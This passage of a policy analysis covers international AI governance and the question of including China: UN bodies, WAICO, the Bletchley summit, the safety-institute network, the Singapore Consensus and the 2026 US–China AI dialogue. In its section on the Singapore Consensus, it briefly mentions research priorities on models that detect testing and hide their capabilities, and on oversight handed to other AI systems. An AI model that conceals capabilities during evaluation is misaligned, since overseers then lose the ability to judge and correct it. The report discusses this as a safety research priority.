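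Chinese officials were more reserved. Two days after the Call's launch, Ma Zhaoxu told the UN Security Council that countries must keep to "the bottom line of peaceful utilization and security and controllability", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025). In Chinese official language, a "bottom line" is also something nobody should cross, but Ma's is too vague to enforce. The ministry's account doesn't mention the Call, and neither does the text of Ma's speech at the Dialogue's launch the next day.

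The deadline is less than a month away, and governments have no such agreement. The campaign calls red lines "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree", which was meant to make them sound achievable. As one example, it cites a principle against mass surveillance and social scoring that all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, have already adopted. The example shows the weakness of that approach, because those members include China, which runs one of the world's largest surveillance systems.

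### A universal forum or a small group

The argument for a small group starts from how few countries build advanced AI. By the Panel's figures, institutions in the United States and China produced 94 of the 107 notable models released in 2025. The two countries also have about 90 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters. An agreement between them would cover nearly all frontier developers, and they could share details of dangerous tests that are too sensitive to circulate among 193 governments.

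The argument for a universal forum is partly about fairness. The Panel cites a UN count of 118 countries that take no part in the main discussions of AI governance, though a cyberattack or an engineered disease could reach any of them. The argument is also practical, because people can run an open-weight model anywhere, and many countries that build no frontier models have chips and data centres. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) notes that the United Arab Emirates has published a framework for frontier risks, and that Brazil and South Korea have passed laws.

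NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes the UN's inclusiveness as both the source of its legitimacy and the reason agreement on substance is so hard.

The worry about dilution is well founded for the Dialogue, where governments put development first and catastrophic risk was not among the areas of convergence. It is less convincing for the Panel. Only two of the eight main findings in the Panel's preliminary report, on testing and on AI agents, are largely about frontier risk, but they are blunt, and the Panel then chose loss of control as the topic of its first brief. The two bodies probably differ because the Panel's members don't need instructions from their governments. Whether members have to negotiate for governments therefore seems to matter more than how broad the membership is.

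The claim that small groups act faster has a mixed record. It looked right in September 2026, when Washington and Beijing agreed on their incident channel within a week of the New York meeting on the 20th, which was reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). The Dialogue, by contrast, will have met twice in the 20 months after its launch.

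But the US and China also let about two years pass between their failed talks in Geneva and the start of a new dialogue in May 2026. Two governments can act quickly, but only if both want to. The Panel works to its own timetable and published its brief on the Hugging Face breach the day after that New York meeting.

The IDAIS scientists who met in Venice in 2024 proposed doing both in turn. In the text that Gardels printed, an international body of national safety authorities would be the "initial coordination mechanism", and could eventually deny market access to countries that broke the standards. States would "need to go further" later to make governance truly global. This seems the most realistic order for binding limits, but latecomers would have to accept rules they hadn't helped to write, which China already complains about.

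### The UN bodies and WAICO

The table compares the two on the functions that a body for catastrophic risk would need.

| What is needed | UN Panel and Dialogue | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Shared scientific assessment | Annual reports and briefs | No announced panel on risk |
| Safety standards | None, though another UN agency works on AI benchmarks | A mandate, but no standard for frontier models |
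| Inspection or verification | None | None announced |
| Emergency communication | None | None announced |
| Joint safety research | None; the Panel reviews existing research | No announced project |
| Wider access to AI | A main theme of the Dialogue | Its first priority |
| Main developer states | The United States and China | China only |
| Permanence | Panel has a three-year remit; Dialogue has one more meeting | A treaty organization with its own Secretariat |

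The UN is clearly ahead of WAICO on evidence and on the participation of both leading powers, although the US sent a fairly junior delegation. WAICO is likely to last longer. Neither can inspect a data centre or pass on an urgent warning, so governments would have to use other venues for those functions, at present mainly the US–China channel.

China presents the two as partners. Speaking at the Dialogue's launch, Ma hoped for "mutual reinforcement" between them. Chinese institutions use both. According to Brookings, CAICT launched an initiative for pooling AI tests and benchmarks at a UN technology summit in Geneva a week before the WAICO signing.

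Western analysts disagree about WAICO. The Brookings writers describe it as part of an attempt to build an "alternative institutional structure". Some experts at their July discussion feared that WAICO and Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains, would together split the debate into two camps. Others thought WAICO was mostly for show. One thought the UN's best role was to coordinate existing bodies, which would leave room for WAICO. Alvin Graylin's view that WAICO is intended as a rival but works in practice as a complement fits the evidence best. The two camps also overlap, since Kazakhstan has joined both WAICO and Pax Silica.

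The UN's Global Dialogue on AI and WAICO have little to compete over on catastrophic risk yet, since they overlap most on training and access. That could change after the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its new co-chairs are supposed to work towards "common understandings" on priorities. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) suggests that they use the Panel's findings as a guide, which would make loss of control more likely to reach the governments' agenda. If the General Assembly doesn't renew the Dialogue after that meeting, WAICO will be the larger of the standing forums where China discusses AI with other governments, and the United States isn't a member.

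## How these judgements affected calls to include or exclude China

China belongs to the UN by right and founded WAICO itself. Elsewhere, Western governments and scientists have had to decide whether to let China in. "Including China" can mean at least five things:

- **Joint science:** researchers from both sides write papers or statements together, usually speaking only for themselves.
- **A summit invitation:** Chinese officials attend an international conference and may sign its declaration.
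- **Membership of a testing network:** a Chinese body works with foreign AISIs on ways to test models, which may include methods they don't publish.
- **An official bilateral dialogue:** American and Chinese officials meet to discuss AI risks.
- **A binding agreement:** both governments accept limits on AI and some way of checking that the other keeps to them.

The later items generally require more of governments, but a dialogue in which officials read out prepared statements may achieve less than a good joint paper.

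Safety advocates have argued for all five, but it is hard to show that they caused any of them. Advocates who organize a meeting clearly affect who attends. An official who repeats advocates' arguments in public may have been persuaded by them, or may be using them to justify a decision made for trade or prestige. A policy that resembles an advocate's proposal is weaker evidence of influence, especially if several other people proposed the same thing.

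### The Bletchley summit

By September 2023 the British government had confirmed it was inviting China to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, said Britain couldn't protect its public from the risks of AI while excluding one of the leading AI countries.

In October Liz Truss wrote to her successor as prime minister, Rishi Sunak, asking him to withdraw China's invitation to the summit. She argued that Beijing saw AI as a tool for state control and national security. She didn't expect China to keep to anything agreed at the summit, and wanted Britain to work with its allies instead. Sunak defended the invitation in a speech on 26 October. He acknowledged that some people wanted China excluded, but said that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers.

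Sunak's reason resembles the advocates' premise that no safeguard works for long if a leading AI country stays outside it. Two people who worried about catastrophic risk also had roles in his government's Frontier AI Taskforce. Ian Hogarth, its chair, had published an essay that spring calling for the race to "God-like AI" to slow down, and Yoshua Bengio sat on its advisory board. The summit's main subject, the dangers of frontier AI, came largely from their field. It isn't publicly known whether Hogarth or Bengio advised Sunak to invite China.

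The IDAIS scientists first met in October, when the invitation was already public, so they can't have prompted it. But their joint statement gave Sunak an example of agreement between Chinese and Western experts.

Britain had other reasons to invite China. Cleverly had visited Beijing at the end of August as part of an effort to repair relations. Sunak also wanted to make Britain a centre of AI diplomacy, and a meeting limited to allies would have done less to achieve that.

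China accepted the invitation, despite what DigiChina later described as "fierce opposition" to its presence. It sent a group of academics led by a vice minister of science and technology, and signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. But Sunak did not include China in the smaller group of governments that agreed with leading companies on the second day to work together on testing models before release.

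Truss's prediction that China would break its word was never really tested, because the Declaration contains hardly any commitments specific enough to break. For the same reason, Sunak's supporters can't point to much that China has done because of the invitation. Chinese experts became interested in founding a safety institute after Britain and the United States announced theirs, but they could have learned about those institutes even if China had not been invited.

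Of the cases here, Bletchley is where a head of government came closest to giving the safety advocates' reason in public, though he also had plenty of reasons of his own.

### The network of safety institutes

At Bletchley, China and the other signatories promised to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". A year later, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes began without China. The US Commerce Department hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. The ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

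China still took part in the wider discussions. Its representatives attended the Seoul summit in May 2024, where the Chinese company Zhipu signed the safety commitments for developers. But China did not join the governments that pledged at the summit to build the network. Some Chinese experts attended parts of the San Francisco meeting as individuals.

DigiChina reported three explanations that observers discussed privately. Chinese bureaucracy may have been slow to create an unfamiliar kind of institution, the organizers may have wanted only "like-minded" partners, or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. DigiChina couldn't tell which was right, but thought the lack of a Chinese institute was at least part of the reason.

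China's lack of an institute can't fully explain its absence from the network. Australia was a founding member, although it didn't announce its own institute until November 2025. The organizers could presumably have included an existing Chinese body too, if they had wanted one and Beijing had been willing to send it. Politics on one side or the other was therefore a likelier obstacle than the missing institute.

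Safety researchers had worked on the question of whom to invite. In October 2024 Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest published a paper on which Chinese bodies might be counterparts to the AISIs. The several candidates included a Shanghai group with a name that suited the role, which had started in July, and the Beijing Institute for AI Safety and Governance, which called itself Beijing-AISI and had started in September. A foreign organizer who picked one of them would have taken sides in a contest between Chinese institutions. Organizers could instead have worked with different bodies for different jobs, such as the Shanghai AI Lab for testing methods and CAICT for company commitments, but then no single body would have represented China as a whole.

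CnAISDA dealt with this in February 2025 by putting eight institutions under one name and offering to represent China in dealings with foreign institutes. The eight did not include the Shanghai group or Beijing-AISI. DigiChina thought the new association might make membership of the network possible, but expected opposition to continue, particularly after DeepSeek released V3 and R1.

China doesn't appear to have joined the network since. The researchers had helped to establish who could represent China, but the lack of a clear representative doesn't seem to have been why the governments in the network hadn't included it.

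Critics have a better argument against admitting China to a testing network than against inviting it to a summit. Summit delegates mostly hear speeches, while network members work on the tests themselves, and knowing the tests may help an attacker or a developer who wants to train a model to pass them. But excluding China has not stopped Chinese researchers from using what the members publish, and the Shanghai AI Lab has used the British institute's testing software.

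### The Singapore Consensus

Chinese and Western testers have found it easier to work together as scientists. Singapore's government held an international exchange on AI safety research in April 2025 and a second on 18 and 19 May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), published in July, sets out the results of the second exchange. Its third lead writer was Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI.

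The steering committee has 14 members. Five work at Chinese organizations: Brian Tse, Xue Lan, Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Lab. All except Tse come from institutions that belong to CnAISDA. Six, including Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, work at North American organizations, and the other three are from Singapore.

This is the clearest case of safety advocates organizing China's inclusion themselves. Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute both supplied writers and helped staff the secretariat, alongside Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency.

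The list of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries also partly avoids the problem with the network. It includes people from the British, Korean and Japanese safety institutes and the European Union's AI Office, along with two from CAICT and several from the Shanghai AI Lab. It also includes staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind alongside staff from Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. However, it includes no US government officials.

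Casper and Mindermann argue that countries compete over AI capabilities but often share an interest in research on managing AI's risks, "at least outside areas of sensitive intellectual property". They think governments and companies can share much of this work with little or no loss of competitive advantage.

That seems right for some of the research they recommend, such as filters that remove images of child abuse from training data. It is less obvious for other priorities, such as finding out what an open-weight model could do if somebody deliberately retrained it to cause harm. A laboratory that published its full method would be showing others how to do this. The contributors agreed on a list of topics, which is much easier than agreeing on which results to share.

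The list deals directly with catastrophic risk. The contributors want tests that still work when a model can detect testing and may hide its capabilities. They also want ways for people to check the oversight of AI when developers have handed much of it to other AI systems. They describe the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem, and it matters that they include staff of Chinese companies.

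A companion report lists ten principles for managing AI agents, including giving an agent no more access than it needs, being able to interrupt it, and keeping people in charge of it. For each principle, the report compares existing rules or guidance in places such as the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union. A government could use these comparisons to find out where its rules already resemble a rival's, without negotiating.

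All the contributors took part in a personal capacity, and the paper describes itself as a scientific consensus rather than a policy document. It also acknowledges that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. Agreement on research priorities therefore does not address a large part of the problem.

The writers hoped that the leaders of the major AI powers, who were due to meet later that year, would agree to share information. One of the writers' priorities was common reporting of serious cyber incidents involving AI. Two months later, Trump and Xi agreed on an incident channel. But no official seems to have credited the Singapore work, and experts in both countries had been suggesting something similar for some time.

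### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The May summit in Beijing produced less on AI than some accounts suggested. China announced afterwards that it would hold a dialogue on AI with the US, but gave no date. About a week later, the US had still issued no similar statement, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Trump's comments on the flight home suggested that the two sides had said little about AI beyond working together on shared safety standards. His trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said they hadn't discussed chip export controls.

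China's commerce ministry spokesperson confirmed on 24 September that the first session of the AI dialogue had taken place that month, as part of the eighth round of trade talks between China and the US (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The dialogue therefore began under officials who worked mainly on tariffs.

Trump and Xi made it more formal during Xi's visit to Washington that week. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The American one establishes a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about SI incidents. The Chinese one uses "AI" instead of "SI" in both places. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence", so the name doesn't mean the two governments are discussing the machines MIRI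 wants to prevent. Wu reported that the leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

Both governments promised another exchange that autumn. The White House said it would happen "by November", while Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) said in November. On 10 November, according to The Straits Times, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping people in command of them.

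Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent announced their understanding on military AI the next day. The understanding is still only a principle, and neither government has explained how it would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted at the end of the month in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

As of early December, the two countries have a named dialogue, a promised incident channel and a principle about military decisions. Neither appears to have published an account of a separate November session, a comparison of testing methods or any use of the channel. These may have happened without being announced, since governments have good reasons not to publish details of tests or hotlines.

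Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Michelle Ng (2026) noted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. The AI dialogue grew out of the trade talks, so a new tariff dispute could interrupt it even if neither side objected to anything said about AI.

### What brought the dialogue about

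Anthropic's limited release of its Mythos model seems to have done more to start the dialogue than any advocate's argument. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute wrote that the release had driven at least part of the momentum before the May summit. Mythos was so good at finding software flaws that discussion moved from general statements about governance to specific weaknesses in networks.

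Lee said Chinese officials first suspected American hype, or a pretext for denying China access. Later they worried that American companies would build powerful hacking tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese telecoms and logistics systems exposed. That gave Beijing a reason to want both rules on misuse and a way to communicate in a crisis. Lee also thought China saw AI agents as a chance to leap ahead, so it would probably pursue both safeguards and faster deployment.

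Paul Triolo drew a bolder conclusion from the same release. He suggested that Washington consider giving China some defensive help, so that a major country didn't remain outside shared efforts to protect critical infrastructure. Neither government has announced anything that goes that far.

Safety concerns affected the outcome in one sense, because Anthropic limited the release of Mythos over its dangers. But the company supports strict chip controls and a large American lead, even though it may have done more for talks with China by building Mythos than groups that had spent years asking for them.

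The timing also makes it hard to credit the advocates with the dialogue. Scott Singer's article calling for talks came out the day before Trump met Xi, when officials had already been preparing for some time. Steven Kelly, Mark Beall and Karson Elmgren visited China in late April and met some officials. Their visit is better evidence of access, but they didn't report that anyone acted on what they said.

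Bessent's plan to compare testing methods closely resembles Singer's proposal. Singer had worked on these questions for years, and American officials may well have read him. But Brookings writers and Chinese experts had also suggested modest exchanges of this kind, and testing is an obvious subject for two governments that want to discuss safety without giving up chips. The resemblance shows that these experts correctly judged what both governments would accept, but not that they influenced the plan.

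Trump also faced pressure at home in September. ChinaTechNews.com noted that the announcement followed weeks of growing calls from technology leaders and politicians for stricter regulation. He didn't want new guardrails, and a dialogue with China let him respond without imposing any. Experts at a Brookings event in October discussed how to make the dialogue practical, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Outside specialists may have more influence at this stage, because the governments have agreed to talk but have settled few details.

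### Bessent's reason for talking

Bessent said that being "in the lead" allowed the United States to talk to China about AI. His reasoning only partly matches the argument for securing a lead before negotiating.

Chris McGuire and Anthropic want the United States to have a much larger AI lead over China than it had in 2026. Bessent treated the existing lead as enough to hold talks with China, and didn't ask China to accept any limits. Unlike Dario Amodei, he didn't suggest using part of the lead for safety.

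Bessent wants to discuss shared risks, misunderstandings, testing and incident reports, which all come from the modest version of the safety case. He treats these topics as separate from the competition with China. According to AsiaOne, he said after Shenzhen that American laboratories needed to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, but that the understanding on military AI had nothing to do with competition. He therefore relied on the safety case to choose topics for the talks, though he justified holding them with the lead-first case.

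The remark may also have been meant for Americans who distrust China. An official who says America is ahead is harder to accuse of negotiating from weakness. If that was the purpose, the remark is weak evidence of what made the talks possible. America was also ahead in May 2024, when the Geneva talks failed.

The terms of the dialogue are close to what McGuire recommended for the time being. The American side kept chip controls out of the discussion and has since tightened them. McGuire would still object to the policy of letting Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips with a licence. It isn't clear whether officials took the idea from him or found it convenient to talk and apply pressure at the same time.

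### Which kinds of inclusion critics accept

National-security critics don't all agree, and some have never commented on a particular case. The table gives the main positions that are on record.

| Kind of inclusion | What has happened | Critics' position |
|---|---|---|
| Joint science | IDAIS since 2023; Singapore in 2025 and 2026 | Little organized opposition, but concern about leaks |
| Summit invitation | Bletchley and Seoul | Truss and others objected; Sunak went ahead |
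| Testing network | China left out in 2024 | Resistance to Chinese participation; no agreed terms for admitting it |
| Official dialogue | First session in September 2026 | McGuire and R Street accept talks but oppose early limits |
| Binding agreement | None | McGuire rejects one for now; R Street and NIPP oppose one |

Critics seem to care more about what the West would have to give up than about how official the contact is. Truss wanted China kept out of the Bletchley summit, while McGuire accepts a government-to-government dialogue on conditions, even though that is more serious than a conference. A dialogue limited to safety leaves export controls in place and commits nobody to anything. A binding agreement would restrict American companies, and critics expect China to cheat.

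Prestige may explain part of the difference. A famous summit gives China a public platform among many governments, which was one of the critics' objections to Bletchley. But prestige can't explain everything, because Trump's meetings with Xi were far more public than most AI conferences. The president's party may matter more. A Republican president arranged the 2026 talks, so Republicans who might have attacked a Democrat for them had a reason to stay quiet. Chinese models were also much stronger by then, which made it harder to argue that China could be ignored. Because these changes happened together, one dialogue isn't enough to separate their effects.

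Joint scientific work has met less resistance because governments can ignore the results, but it still faces political limits. For example, universities and companies may turn down projects with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence because of US trade restrictions on the academy, even if no critic objects.

The kinds of inclusion may overlap. If American officials compare testing methods with China, as Bessent expects, China will get some of what membership of the testing network would have offered. McGuire's conditions would probably allow officials to share general advice on how to organize a test. Sharing the tasks used to measure whether a model can break into a power station would be much harder to justify to him, and Singer, who supports the talks, would not share the most sensitive parts either.
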